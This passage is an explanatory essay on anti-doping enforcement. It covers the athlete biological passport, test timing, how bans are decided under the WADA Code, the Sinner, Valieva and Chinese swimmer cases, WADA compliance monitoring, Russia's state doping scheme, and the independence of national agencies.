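The athlete biological passport can also provide evidence of doping when no laboratory has found a drug. It records one athlete's measurements over time, including markers of red blood cells, steroids and growth hormone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cyclist's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has stayed between 142 and 148 grams per litre in eight samples. Just before a major race it rises to 164. If healthy athletes commonly range from 130 to 170, a limit for the whole population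 would miss the change, but comparing the cyclist's samples would reveal it.

A statistical model uses an athlete's earlier samples to predict a range for the next one. If that range covers 99% of clean values, one clean value in 100 will fall outside it. Altitude, illness and dehydration can also change blood values. An unusual result is therefore a reason for experts to examine the whole profile and for the organisation to consider more tests. If the evidence is strong enough, the organisation can charge the athlete with using a banned substance or method.

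The passport avoids some of the unfairness that Viret and colleagues see in uniform limits, but it requires closer agreement between laboratories' results. If one laboratory's readings are always slightly high, an athlete whose samples start going there will seem to have changed. For one steroid, Meija and Barroso's new statistical model found significant bias at four laboratories. The older method had flagged only two of them. Laboratories that measure passport blood markers now take part in monthly comparisons.

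The method has other weaknesses. Small, regular doses may keep an athlete's values inside the predicted range, and someone who was already doping when the record began will have a misleading baseline. Blood cells also deteriorate quickly, so WADA approves some laboratories solely to analyse these blood samples, so that they don't have to travel too far. It let Bloemfontein continue this analysis during the suspension.

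### Choosing the moment

Endurance Sportswire's *I've Been a Doping Control Officer for 35 Years* (2026) describes race-day testing as the easy part, because athletes do most of their training out of sight. Athletes also know when the race is, so a rider can stop taking EPO in time to pass the test and still benefit. EPO can leave the urine within days, while the extra red blood cells it produces last for weeks.

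To test without warning, organisations need to know where athletes are. Athletes in a registered testing pool, usually those at the highest level or at greatest risk, file their whereabouts in advance and name a daily 60-minute slot when testers can find them. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months are a violation. Testers can come at other times, but between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. they should generally have a serious and specific suspicion. WADA also requires athletes who retire from the pool to give six months' notice before they compete again, so that nobody can briefly retire to dope unobserved.

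More tests help, though less than one might expect. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of catching a particular doper, and that the results are independent. The chance that five tests all miss is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of catching the doper at least once is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Suppose each test has a 10% chance of catching a doper, and the results are independent. Five tests would then catch about 41% of dopers, and it would take 22 to catch 90%. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence probably overstates how well repeated testing works. If half of all dopers use a drug the test can never find, and the other half face a 20% chance of detection each time, a single test still catches 10% on average, but five tests catch only about 34%, and no number of tests can catch more than half.

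Timing tests better can catch more dopers than adding tests. If intelligence or an unusual biological passport raises each test's chance of detection to 30%, two tests catch 51% of dopers, more than five tests at 10% each. This is the argument for targeted testing, in which an organisation picks athletes because of their results, injuries, sudden improvement or other warning signs.

WADA sets the criteria for choosing which athletes to test and when, and organisations have to assess the risk of doping in each sport. But federations and NADOs make most of the choices, which affect the results as much as anything done in the laboratory. An agency could use an excellent laboratory, follow every rule on samples and still catch few dopers if it tested its best athletes mainly at events they had known about for months.

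## How local bodies decide cases and penalties

After a laboratory reports a banned substance, a local body usually decides the case, and few cases go on to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). By 2022, India's first-instance panel had heard 1,206 doping cases. Only 14 cases involving Indian athletes had reached CAS, and the athlete had brought the appeal in just one of them.

### From notice to appeal

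Procedures vary between bodies, but a contested case under the 2027 Code goes through these stages:

1. Notification. The responsible body may publish the athlete's name at this point but does not have to.
2. Provisional suspension. Even where this is mandatory, the body can lift it if the athlete makes a well-founded case that the outcome will be no violation, no fault or a mere reprimand for contamination. Time served counts towards any ban.
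3. Explanation. The athlete tries to show how the drug got into the sample. This can be difficult months later, when the food or supplement has gone.
4. Charge. If the body is not satisfied, it sends a charge stating the rule and the ban it wants. The athlete has 20 days to accept both in return for the discount.
5. Hearing. The body must prove the violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", which is more than a balance of probability but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Athletes usually need to prove their side only on the balance of probability. A panel can hold it against athletes if they refuse to appear.
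6. Decision. The panel gives written reasons, including why it did not impose the maximum penalty if it chose a lower one.
7. Appeal. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless the appeal body orders otherwise.

### Strict liability and fault

Strict liability determines whether there was a violation, but the length of the ban depends largely on fault, meaning how far the athlete fell short of the care expected. In individual sports, an athlete whose violation is found through a test at a competition also loses their result there, whatever the degree of fault. Houben (2007) explains that even an innocent athlete may have had an advantage over the others.

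Soek (2006), in *The Strict Liability Principle and the Human Rights of the Athlete*, asks whether strict liability breaks the principle of no punishment without guilt. Soek argues that doping cases should follow principles of criminal law, because professionals have little real choice about accepting the rules. According to Houben, the drafters of the Code thought strict liability was the most effective way to fight doping. Separating the violation from the ban meets part of Soek's objection, since an athlete who proves a complete lack of fault gets no ban. But the athlete has to prove it, and even then still loses the result.

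"No fault" is also a narrow category. WADA's commentary gives the example of an athlete who was sabotaged by a competitor despite taking every care. It excludes athletes whose supplement was contaminated, whose doctor gave them a drug without telling them, or whose spouse spiked their food. At most, these athletes can get a shorter ban by showing that their fault was not significant.

Strict liability determines whether an athlete has committed a violation, not how long the ban lasts. Critics sometimes blame it for the length of bans as well. In *The Anti-Doping Dilemma*, Patel, Haberlin-Chambers and Brecker illustrate the rigidity of strict liability with the case of a professional boxer who was banned for four years despite arguing that he had not taken the drug intentionally. Four years is the penalty for athletes who test positive for a serious substance and cannot show that they did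 not mean to take it, so the harshness comes from requiring the athlete to prove a lack of intent.

### The scale of bans

The Code treats some drugs as "specified substances", which athletes are more likely to have taken for reasons other than doping. Steroids and EPO are non-specified. For a first violation, the main bans from 2027 are these:

| Violation | Standard ban | Main adjustments for intent or fault |
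|---|---|---|
| Non-specified substance | 4 years | 2 years if the athlete shows the source and a lack of intent, then less for low fault |
| Specified substance | 2 years | 4 years if the organisation proves intent; down to a reprimand if fault was not significant |
| Contaminated source, without significant fault | None to 2 years | Depends on the degree of fault |
| Evading or refusing a test, or tampering | 4 years | 2 to 4 years in exceptional circumstances |
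| Three whereabouts failures | 2 years | Down to 1 year |
| Trafficking, or giving athletes banned drugs | 4 years to life | Depends on seriousness |

The first two rows differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. With a steroid, the athlete must disprove intent, whereas with a specified substance the organisation must prove it. So if one athlete tests positive for a steroid and another for a specified substance, and neither knows how the drug got into their body, the first can be banned for four years and the second for two.

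Regardless of fault, athletes who confess before anyone suspects them can have their ban halved, and those who help expose other people's doping can have up to three-quarters of it suspended. Aggravating circumstances can add up to two years. A third violation usually means a ban for life.

An invented case shows how much is left to local judgement. A runner tests positive for a steroid and faces 48 months. She proves that it came from a cream that a pharmacist had wrongly told her was safe, and that she had no intention of doping, which brings the ban down to 24 months. If the agency also accepts that her fault was not significant, it can choose any figure from 12 to 24 months. Suppose it asks for 16 months and she accepts within 20 days:

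16 × 0.75 = 12 months

The shared Code sets the range of penalties, but the local body decides whether to believe the athlete and how careless she was. If she says a cream caused her positive test, an agency that doesn't believe her could ask for the full 48-month ban, while one that does could ask for a shorter one, based on the same laboratory report.

*Breaking down the process for determining a basic sanction* (Rigozzi, Haas and colleagues, 2015) notes that writers had seldom examined in detail how fault should determine a ban, and proposes a step-by-step method. The Court of Arbitration for Sport also offered guidance in 2013, when it cut the tennis player Marin Čilić's ban from nine months to four. It divided the possible range of 0 to 24 months into three bands for light, normal and considerable fault.

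### Do similar cases bring similar bans?

Before the Code, rules differed so much between sports that a test result that led to proceedings in one might not even bring a charge in another. Soek worked on a study for the European Commission that documented these differences among the Olympic sports federations and 525 national sports organisations in the European Union. The Code has removed most of the differences in the rules, so any remaining differences in outcomes should come mainly from how bodies apply them.

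Bans still vary a lot, even within a single sport. *Doping offences in male professional tennis* covers 47 cases from 2003 to 2014. The average ban was 11 months, but individual bans ranged from nothing to 30 months. *Doping Control in Male Soccer Players in Brazil*, a ten-year study, breaks down the outcomes by type of drug:

| Outcome | Stimulants (34 players) | Anabolic agents (15 players) |
|---|---|---|
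| Acquitted | 4 | 2 |
| Up to 6 months | 12 | 3 |
| 6 to 12 months | 7 | 1 |
| More than 18 months | 11 | 9 |

Players with long bans were more likely to have used anabolic agents, as one would expect. The spread of bans among stimulant users looks more worrying, but stimulants range from cocaine to ingredients in cold remedies, and the figures don't include each player's explanation. Neither study matches cases by drug, source and fault, so neither can show whether a short ban was lenient or deserved.

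De Hon and van Bottenburg (2017), in *True Dopers or Negligent Athletes?*, used the length of bans from 2010 to 2012 to assess how much at fault the athletes had been. De Hon has estimated that panels considered up to 40% of violations not to involve an intentional cheat. This method is useful for judging whom the system catches, but it can't reveal leniency because it assumes that the panels got the bans right.

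The best evidence across countries concerns procedure. In cases from 2009 to 2015, Indian panels took much longer than those in Canada and New Zealand, and far fewer Indian athletes had lawyers. In all three countries, athletes with lawyers were more likely to get a reduced penalty. This may be partly because athletes with good cases are more willing to pay for a lawyer. But if lawyers do make the difference, two equally careless athletes can receive different bans from equally strict panels because only one had a lawyer.

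Mistakes by local bodies can matter as much as leniency. Star (2022), in *The quest for harmonisation in anti-doping*, reports accusations of serious errors by Indian tribunals. In one case, the athlete alleged that an official had kept his urine sample overnight in a home refrigerator. Samples from four athletes also tested positive at the Delhi laboratory but negative when a laboratory in Rome retested them. Star partly blames a lack of money, and quotes the head of the Dutch agency saying that the Code requires more than even the most developed agencies can manage.

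Panels in different countries also have little reason to follow one another's decisions. The sports lawyer Gregory Ioannidis told a conference that similar circumstances often lead to different penalties, partly because panels rarely apply precedents from other countries or sports (Play the Game, 2019). When Britain's anti-doping panel judged the boxer Dillian Whyte, it did not have to follow an earlier CAS decision.

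In the published research, bans differ widely, and access to a lawyer probably accounts for some of the difference. Some local bodies may well be lenient, but these studies don't show how many.

### Why WADA's right to appeal matters

WADA can appeal any local decision on a violation or a ban, including a decision not to bring a case. Its deadline is normally 21 days after everyone else's, so it can first see whether anyone else appeals.

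WADA can also request the complete case file within 15 days of receiving the decision. It then has at least 21 days from the file's arrival to appeal, so an agency can't use up the appeal period by withholding documents.

This power probably does more for equality than trying to make first decisions uniform would. Dozens of panels, working in different languages and hearing different witnesses, will never judge carelessness the same way, and a fixed ban for every steroid case would punish the deceived runner as harshly as a deliberate doper. A lenient first decision does lasting harm only if it stands. The prospect of an appeal may also make a panel more careful, since it must explain any leniency in writing to someone who can challenge it.

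The case of the Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva shows that central review can overturn a local decision, but can be slow to do so. She tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, in December 2021. A Russian panel found her not at fault. WADA appealed, and CAS banned her for four years, but not until January 2024, almost two years after she had skated at the Beijing Olympics.

CAS panels don't always agree with each other, either. Wolters Kluwer's *Assessing Threshold for Doping Violation in Sports* compares three cases in which panels set different standards for athletes trying to prove where a drug came from or that they had not meant to cheat. Appeals also correct lenient penalties more reliably than harsh ones, because WADA can afford to appeal when a ban is too short, while an athlete whose ban is too long may not be able to pay for a case in Lausanne.

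### Jannik Sinner

The Italian tennis player Jannik Sinner, who was about to become world number one, twice tested positive for traces of the steroid clostebol in March 2024. He said that his physiotherapist had cut a finger, treated it with a clostebol spray that Sinner's fitness trainer had bought in Italy, and then massaged him without gloves. The International Tennis Integrity Agency accepted this explanation, and in August an independent tribunal found that Sinner bore no fault. He lost his ranking points and prize money from the Indian Wells tournament but received no ban.

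WADA appealed on 26 September, more than five weeks after the decision. It did not dispute how the drug had reached him, but argued that athletes are responsible for the carelessness of the people they employ, so the finding of "no fault" was wrong. It asked for a ban of one to two years.

CAS never ruled on the case because Sinner and WADA agreed in February 2025 to a three-month ban, from 9 February to 4 May. WADA accepted that he had not meant to cheat and had gained no advantage. Under the rules then in force, a panel that found him even slightly at fault would have had to ban him for at least a year, because the lighter penalties for contamination did not cover a medicine whose label named the drug.

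Sinner's three-month ban is a defensible punishment for failing to supervise his physiotherapist, but the way it was decided is harder to defend. It was set by an agreement whose terms nobody can appeal, and it ended before the French Open, so he missed no Grand Slam tournament. Novak Djokovic said that most players thought the process unfair. They could point to Stefano Battaglino, a much lower-ranked Italian who also blamed a massage for a clostebol finding. He could not prove it, and CAS upheld his four-year ban. The Code justifies different results when one player has proof and the other does not, but a player with a full-time team and good lawyers is better placed to find that proof.

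The wider contamination rule in the 2027 Code should make such deals less necessary. In a case like Sinner's, a panel will be able to impose anything from a reprimand to a two-year ban, and the athlete will be able to appeal the penalty.

### The 23 Chinese swimmers

Twenty-three leading Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, the drug in Valieva's case, at a meet in Shijiazhuang in January 2021. Investigators from China's public security ministry later found traces of the drug in the kitchen of the swimmers' hotel. CHINADA, the national agency, concluded that their food had been contaminated and that they had committed no violation. It did not suspend any of them or publish anything about the cases. WADA reviewed the file, and neither it nor World Aquatics appealed. Several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned of the tests only in April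 2024, from the *New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD.

WADA said it had no evidence to disprove contamination. The amounts were tiny, and some swimmers' results switched between positive and negative within a short time, which did not fit deliberate doping. The swimmers came from different regions and had stayed in the same hotel. Pandemic restrictions prevented WADA from investigating on site, and outside lawyers advised it not to appeal.

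Critics, led by Travis Tygart of the US Anti-Doping Agency, objected to the explanation and the procedure. Nobody had shown how a heart drug got into a hotel kitchen, and the investigators who found it there, more than two months after the tests, worked for the Chinese state. Even if the explanation was true, strict liability should have led to a finding of a violation without fault. The swimmers would then have faced provisional suspension, lost their results from the meet and had their names published. Patel and colleagues report that the contrast with Valieva's four-year ban prompted accusations of inconsistent enforcement. The dispute also contributed to the US decision to withhold its dues from WADA.

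In 2024, Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor, reviewed the case for WADA and found that it had not favoured China and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable. Critics objected that WADA had chosen him. A committee set up by World Aquatics also reviewed the case that year and found no mismanagement or cover-up by the federation. Cottier's main task was to judge WADA's conduct, and neither review settled where the drug came from.

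WADA's choice is easier to understand given the ban it could have expected to win. Sinner had hired the people whose carelessness caused his positive test, but the swimmers had no control over a hotel kitchen, so CAS might well have found them not at fault and imposed no ban. However, the swimmers had weaker evidence for their explanation than Sinner, who could name the spray, the person who bought it and the person who used it. The procedural objection also seems right, even if the food was contaminated.

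Under the 2027 Code, CHINADA would have had to notify the swimmers, suspend them provisionally and consult the independent expert before dropping the case. The example in WADA's commentary is very similar, with several athletes, a probable contaminated source and a reasonable chance of showing no fault. The public might still not have found out, because publishing a finding of no fault generally requires the athlete's consent.

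### Equal conduct, equal punishment

One argument for leaving penalties to local bodies is that an athlete's fault can depend on details such as what a pharmacist said, how a label was worded or what training the athlete had received. A panel that knows the language and the country can judge these better than one in Lausanne. Local decisions are also cheaper, and CAS would struggle to hear every case from the beginning. In some countries, only a hearing body may set a ban, so the national agency cannot agree on one with the athlete.

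The objection to letting local bodies set penalties is that a ban applies worldwide, so its length should not depend on who ordered the test. If a Spanish panel bans a cyclist for six months when a Danish panel would have imposed two years, rivals in every country face that cyclist 18 months sooner. Ram (2012) describes a lasting tension between harmonised rules and judging each case individually.

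Local knowledge is a good reason to let local panels find the facts, but a much weaker reason for panels that agree on the facts, and on how careless the athlete was, to choose different bans. More detailed common guidance, like the bands CAS used for Čilić, could make bans more consistent without moving hearings to Lausanne. Panels would also need to read one another's decisions. The Code requires organisations to publish the name, the violation and the penalty in most cases, but publishing the full decision is optional, and India has not routinely done so.

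## Who enforces the rules against the enforcers

WADA's right to appeal can correct a bad decision, but it doesn't help if an agency warned the athlete in advance, threw the sample away or never tested the athlete at all. To catch those failures, WADA has to examine the agencies, which is called compliance monitoring.

### Compliance on paper and in practice

A signatory complies on paper if its rules, and its country's laws where relevant, match the Code, and in practice if it does what those rules require. For example, if an agency's rules demand unannounced tests but its officers phone athletes the evening before, a legal review of the rulebook would not reveal the problem.

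Organisations can have compliant rules and still fall far short in practice. According to WADA's *2022 Compliance Annual Report* (2023), every signatory had compliant rules or legislation by early 2022. That year WADA sent a detailed questionnaire to 117 federations and national agencies and three event organisers. It then issued 111 reports to the federations and agencies, listing more than 2,000 failings, or about 18 per report.

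Written rules can also fall out of compliance. Twelve national agencies received reports that year about their countries' legislation, in some cases because a parliament had passed a law without showing it to WADA first.

### From questionnaire to formal notice

WADA's *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2025) sets out the procedure that applies from January 2027. The first version took effect in April 2018.

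WADA sends each signatory a self-assessment questionnaire no more than once every three years and compares the answers with other evidence, such as the test records in its database. It also audits some signatories, choosing them by risk. An audit visit usually lasts two or three days, and the signatory gets at least a month to prepare. Agencies, like athletes, presumably behave differently when they know someone is coming to check. But auditors need documents and staff to be available, and they can use tips from whistleblowers to look beyond what the agency has prepared.

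WADA ranks each failing by seriousness, which determines how long the signatory has to correct it:

| Rank | Examples | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | No unannounced testing; no fair hearings; ignoring WADA's questionnaire | Up to 3 months |
| High Priority | Poor records of who held a sample; late publication of decisions | Up to 6 months |
| General | No process for keeping banned athletes out of competition | Up to 9 months |

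Surprisingly, entering test forms in the database within 21 days is ranked Critical, while a national agency's operational independence is only High Priority. It is easier, though, to prove that a form was late than that an agency lacks independence.

A signatory that misses its deadline gets one extension of up to three months. The case then goes to the Compliance Review Committee. WADA told the OECD that this committee had an independent chair, one representative each from sport, governments and athletes, and two compliance experts from outside sport. The committee can recommend putting the signatory on a watchlist, with four more months to carry out an agreed plan, or nine if the problem is its rules or legislation. Otherwise, it can recommend a formal notice alleging non-compliance.

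WADA's Executive Committee, which includes representatives of governments and sports bodies, decides whether to send the notice. If it disagrees with the review committee, it must return the case for reconsideration, but it can then decide for itself. The review committee can therefore delay political interference and make it more visible, but cannot prevent it.

The signatory has 21 days to dispute the notice and must normally pay 5,000 Swiss francs towards WADA's costs. If it does nothing, the notice becomes a final decision. If it disputes the notice, the case goes to CAS, where WADA has to prove non-compliance on the balance of probabilities. The disputed penalties do not take effect unless CAS orders them.

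An agency that used every extension could leave a Critical failing uncorrected for almost 14 months before any penalty: three months to correct it, three more as a last chance, four on the watchlist, three weeks to dispute the notice and about three months at CAS. This total excludes the waits between steps, which can be long. WADA audited Kenya's agency in May 2024, alleged non-compliance in September 2025, and then put the agency on the watchlist with a deadline of 2 March 2026, 22 months after the audit. WADA has a fast track for urgent cases involving Critical requirements.

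WADA does not normally start this process over a single bad decision in an athlete's case. It appeals the decision if it can, and warns the signatory only after a significant number of such decisions.

### What a country can lose

Penalties depend on the rank of the failing and grow if the signatory does not correct it. For a national agency, the starting points are these:

| Rank | At first | After 12 months | After 24 months |
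|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A fine; outside supervision or takeover of its work; no international events in the country for a set period; officials barred from events | Athletes excluded unless they can compete as neutrals; no flag or anthem | Suspension of recognition by the Olympic Movement |
| High Priority | A fine; outside supervision or takeover; no new hosting rights | A further fine; officials barred from events | Athletes excluded unless they can compete as neutrals |
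| General | Paid assistance and monitoring | Outside supervision; no seats on other signatories' boards | Supervision of all its work |

A federation with a Critical failing can have its sport removed from the Olympics. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) can depart from these starting penalties. Bad faith, such as a cover-up, brings much heavier penalties.

WADA depends on others to carry out most of this. The federations have to move their championships unless that is practically impossible, and the IOC has to keep the flag out of the Olympic stadium. Not doing so is itself a Critical failing. The flag rule covers ceremonies and official displays at the venue, but not spectators' flags or an athlete's shirt.

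Before excluding athletes, the bodies involved must consider whether those athletes could compete as neutrals, for instance by showing that someone reliable had tested them for long enough. A signatory that corrects its failings before any penalty takes effect generally avoids the penalty. If the case has already reached the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the signatory may still have to pay costs and accept measures that make up for the harm.

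### Many corrections, few penalties

WADA told the OECD, in an account written after December 2020, that it had identified more than 10,000 corrective actions since 2017 and that signatories had carried out more than 6,000. In 2019 it opened 44 enforcement procedures and referred 15 signatories to the review committee. Thirteen resolved their problems before the committee met, and the committee recommended formal allegations against the other two.

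Later years look similar. WADA opened 52 procedures in 2021, while it was clearing a backlog from the pandemic, and 39 in 2022. That year it declared one federation non-compliant and put three national agencies on the watchlist. By late 2025 only three signatories were non-compliant: the national agencies of Russia and Sri Lanka, and the International Fitness and Bodybuilding Federation. Côte d'Ivoire's agency, for example, stayed off the list by correcting its failings within 21 days of a formal notice, which WADA then withdrew.

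Most signatories act once WADA threatens them, but it is harder to tell whether this makes them better at catching dopers. The totals count a new programme of surprise tests and the addition of a missing education plan as one correction each. Between the 2017 and 2022 questionnaires, the number of failings at the same federations and agencies fell by 22%, even though WADA had added requirements, while the number of Critical failings rose by 8%.

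WADA also argues that audits work, because 33 of the 44 signatories it audited between the two questionnaires had fewer failings in the second. This is weak evidence because failings fell among signatories as a whole, and WADA tends to audit those it has reason to worry about, which have more room to improve.

WADA's findings also depend on the data it has. Testing accounted for the most failings in 2022, which WADA attributes partly to its good data on tests. Positive results that have been concealed do not appear in that data.

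### Russia

On paper, Russia had much of what the Code required, including a national agency, RUSADA, and an accredited laboratory in Moscow. In December 2014 the German broadcaster ARD aired allegations of organised doping in Russian athletics, which neither a questionnaire nor an audit had exposed. Its main sources were Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for RUSADA, and his wife Yuliya, an 800-metre runner.

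In November 2015, a commission set up by WADA and led by its former president, Dick Pound, reported widespread cheating in athletics. It said that the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had destroyed more than 1,400 samples shortly before a WADA visit. WADA suspended the laboratory and declared RUSADA non-compliant.

Rodchenkov fled to the United States and described how the concealment had worked. The Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren investigated for WADA and largely confirmed his account in two reports in 2016. When a screening test in Moscow suggested a banned drug, the laboratory told the sports ministry. A deputy minister decided which athletes to protect, and the laboratory reported their samples as negative.

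This method would not work at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where foreign experts were present in the laboratory. Staff there passed samples through a hole in the wall at night. Officers of the FSB, the Russian security service, opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and the staff replaced the urine with clean urine the athletes had given months earlier. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had been involved in the concealment or had benefited from it.

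Russia's testing agency, laboratory and sports bodies were separate organisations, but the ministry could direct all of them.

WADA could declare RUSADA non-compliant in 2015, but it had no fixed scale of penalties, so other bodies decided the consequences. Before the 2016 Games in Rio, the IOC left the decision to each sport's federation. Athletics excluded every Russian but one, most other sports admitted most of their Russian athletes, and the Paralympic committee excluded the whole Russian team. In 2017, WADA drafted and adopted the first compliance standard in six months. It told the OECD that this was a record for one of its standards.

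In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data. Many athletes objected because WADA had softened an earlier demand that Russia accept McLaren's findings. WADA's experts copied the data in January 2019 and compared it with a copy that a whistleblower had supplied. The Russian version lacked hundreds of suspicious results. Somebody had deleted or altered files, some of them after WADA set that condition, and had planted messages suggesting that Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes.

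In December 2019 WADA proposed four years of penalties. Russia would lose its flag and anthem at the Olympics and world championships, and could not host them or send government officials to them. Russian athletes could compete only as neutrals, and only if they could show that neither the scheme nor the altered data implicated them. RUSADA disputed the penalties.

On 17 December 2020, CAS agreed that RUSADA was non-compliant but cut the penalty period to two years. It also let Russians wear the national colours on their uniforms and compete without first showing that they had no part in the scheme. The panel said that it had considered proportionality and the need to encourage the next generation of Russian athletes to take part in clean sport, and that its lighter penalties did not validate what the Russian authorities had done.

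The penalties ended in December 2022, but RUSADA remained non-compliant. In 2023 WADA opened a second case because Russia's sports law did not fully match the Code, and RUSADA took that to CAS as well. Russia has since amended the law. In August 2026 its sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, said that the two sides were settling the case and that WADA could reinstate RUSADA in the autumn after an audit, according to a Russian state media report, *Degtyarev Expects RUSADA's Reinstatement in the Autumn* (Balakirev, 2026). A WADA update on 6 November still listed the agency as non-compliant, according to *Who Checks Russia's Skiers?* (Teige, 2026).

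Russian athletes have been returning anyway. Sports bodies excluded many of them after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, for reasons unrelated to doping, and those exclusions are now ending. The IOC suspended the Russian Olympic Committee in October 2023 for taking in sports bodies from occupied Ukrainian regions, and provisionally lifted the suspension in July 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *IOC lifts Russia suspension, athletes to return to international competitions*, 2026). By then, the return to international sport was already well under way (Garvey, *Where Can Russian Athletes Compete After the IOC's Provisional Ban Lift?*, 2026). On 30 October, CAS (2026) ordered ice hockey's federation to readmit Russian teams, which it had kept out on security grounds. The teams can play at the world junior championship in December, even though Russia's anti-doping agency is non-compliant.

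### Who paid for it

The ministry and the security service ran the cover-up, but neither had signed the Code, so WADA could bring its case only against RUSADA. RUSADA did not control the laboratory's data when somebody altered it. CAS ordered RUSADA to pay a fine of no more than $100,000 and to contribute about $1.3 million towards WADA's investigation.

Athletes bore the most visible penalties. In 2016 the Paralympic committee excluded all Russian athletes, clean and doped alike. The penalties were much milder after the CAS ruling. Russians competed in Tokyo and Beijing under the initials of their Olympic committee, "ROC", and won 71 medals in Tokyo.

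Some penalties also still fall on athletes whose own conduct was at issue. On 27 November 2026, the International Testing Agency announced penalties for four Russian rowers in *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers*. The penalties were based on WADA's investigations and laboratory data.

The Russian state lost some prestige and some events. St Petersburg still staged matches in football's European Championship in 2021, because the hosting ban did not cover them. The ban on officials exempted guests of the host country's leader, and Vladimir Putin attended the opening of the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics at Xi Jinping's invitation.

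The 2027 standard specifies which state officials a ban covers, including heads of state, ministers, judges, and police and army officers ranked captain or above. But it keeps the exception for guests of a host country's leader. After a year, WADA can also recommend that governments withhold public money from a non-compliant agency. If the government caused the failure, this penalty could punish the agency for the government's misconduct and leave the state unpunished.

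Penalties that reach athletes can still be justified. A state that runs a doping programme wants medals under its own flag, so taking away the flag removes part of what it was cheating for. WADA also argues, citing two CAS rulings, that excluding a country's athletes may sometimes be necessary to restore fair competition and change behaviour. That argument is most convincing when nobody can tell which athletes are clean. It is much weaker for an athlete whom reliable agencies abroad have tested for years, which is why it matters that such athletes can compete as neutrals.

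### When an enforcer acts against its own side

A simple model helps explain when central checks will work. Suppose an agency has evidence against a national champion. Acting on it has a local cost, *C*, which includes lost medals, angry officials and legal bills. If the agency does nothing, there is a probability *p* that WADA finds out and imposes a penalty, *F*. An agency that cares only about these costs will act if:

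*p* × *F* > *C*

In this example, which uses invented units, an agency loses 20 locally if it sanctions a champion and 100 if it is caught protecting one. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected penalty is 10, so the agency protects the champion. At 30%, the expected penalty is 30, so the agency sanctions the champion. The break-even chance is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%.

The local loss from sanctioning an unknown athlete might be only 2, so a 2% chance of being caught in a cover-up would be enough to deter the agency. The same agency could therefore prosecute dozens of minor athletes, and appear active in the statistics, while protecting its stars.

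The model also shows a weakness in letting signatories escape penalties by correcting their failings. Suppose the agency can still bring the case after WADA finds out, at the same cost of 20, and then pays no penalty. With a 30% chance of being caught, the expected cost of waiting is:

0.3 × 20 = 6

Acting now costs 20, so the agency waits, and a larger penalty would make no difference. This fits the pattern of signatories that correct their failings just before a penalty. But many of them may have been short of staff, and punishing every failing immediately would give agencies a reason to hide their problems from WADA. It seems better to forgive ordinary failings than deliberate concealment. WADA found old cover-ups hard to punish under the earlier standard, which was written for failings that a signatory could still fix. The 2027 fast track lets WADA allege that a signatory "was" non-compliant,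 although the general rule against penalising corrected failings still applies to fast-track cases.

Now suppose that a ministry makes the decision, as in Russia, and bears only a tenth of the penalty because the rest falls on athletes and the agency. Even if WADA were certain to find out, the ministry would lose only 10, less than the 20 it would lose by acting. Tripling the penalty to 300 would deter the ministry if detection were certain, but it would also triple the harm to everyone else. If the chance of detection were 30%, the ministry would expect to lose only 9 even with the tripled penalty.

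The model treats the chance of being caught as fixed, although a state can lower it by hiding evidence and WADA can raise it by protecting whistleblowers. It leaves out delay, which matters to a minister who may have left office before CAS decides the case. It also assumes that agencies could comply if they wanted to, but fining an agency that lacks resources would not help it pay for more tests. In 2022, 24% of the larger signatories that answered WADA's questionnaire did not have the resources to meet the Code's requirements, and most of these were national agencies.

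People within an enforcement agency can have different motives, and some enforce the rules because they believe in them. RUSADA's director general, Yury Ganus, publicly criticised the Russian authorities over the altered data. The Russian Olympic and Paralympic Committees, which had founded the agency, dismissed him in August 2020 after an audit alleged financial irregularities. Ganus denied the allegations. Less than four months later, CAS imposed the penalties on RUSADA.

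## Independence and who pays

Whether RUSADA was independent when its founders dismissed Ganus depends on what one means by the word.

### Four separate questions

"Independence" can refer to the answer to any of these questions:

1. Who funds the body?
2. Who appoints its leaders and can dismiss them?
3. Who selects what it tests?
4. Who decides the cases?

A government that funds an agency can weaken it by withholding money, without intervening in any individual case. If it also appoints the director, it can choose someone more cautious when the term ends. The people who select athletes for testing can avoid testing a champion, and those who decide cases can accept a weak excuse.

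Bias in choosing whom to test is probably the hardest kind to detect, because WADA can request the file on a lenient decision and appeal the decision, but there is no file to request when an athlete was never tested.

In the 1980s the Australian Institute of Sport both supported elite athletes and ran their drug tests. iNADO recounts that a Senate inquiry called the institute's testing policy "worse than no drug program at all", because athletes who doped could point to the programme as evidence that they were clean.

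The 2027 Code mainly protects national anti-doping agencies' independence in testing and handling cases. It bars people who run sports bodies or government departments from involvement in an agency's operations, and lets the agency decide how to divide its budget. But its definition of operational independence does not cover the size of that budget or the choice of director, so a ministry barred from interfering in a case could still halve the agency's grant.

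### Independence and accountability

A testing agency needs independence, meaning freedom from interference in its decisions, and accountability, meaning that it must explain those decisions to someone who can act if they are bad. But the powers used to hold an agency accountable can also be used to interfere with it. A minister who can dismiss a corrupt director can also dismiss an honest one. The Russian committees that removed Ganus cited an audit.

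iNADO argues that accountability is part of good governance and does not harm an agency's independence. One of its own examples suggests that this is too simple. Australia's later anti-doping authority, a government body, investigated drug use in professional football and rugby in the months before an election that the government expected to lose. A court later heard evidence that the government had tried to influence how and when the agency investigated. A minister might well describe such pressure as holding the agency to account.

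The conflict is smaller when outsiders review finished work. Auditors can check the accounts, the testing figures and a sample of closed cases without telling anyone how to handle an open one. iNADO recommends published audited accounts and periodic reviews of this kind. But outside reviewers can miss a great deal. A Council of Europe group visited Russia in 2013 to check the country's compliance, and the group's report contained nothing like the problems that emerged soon afterwards.

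### WADA, national agencies and the ITA

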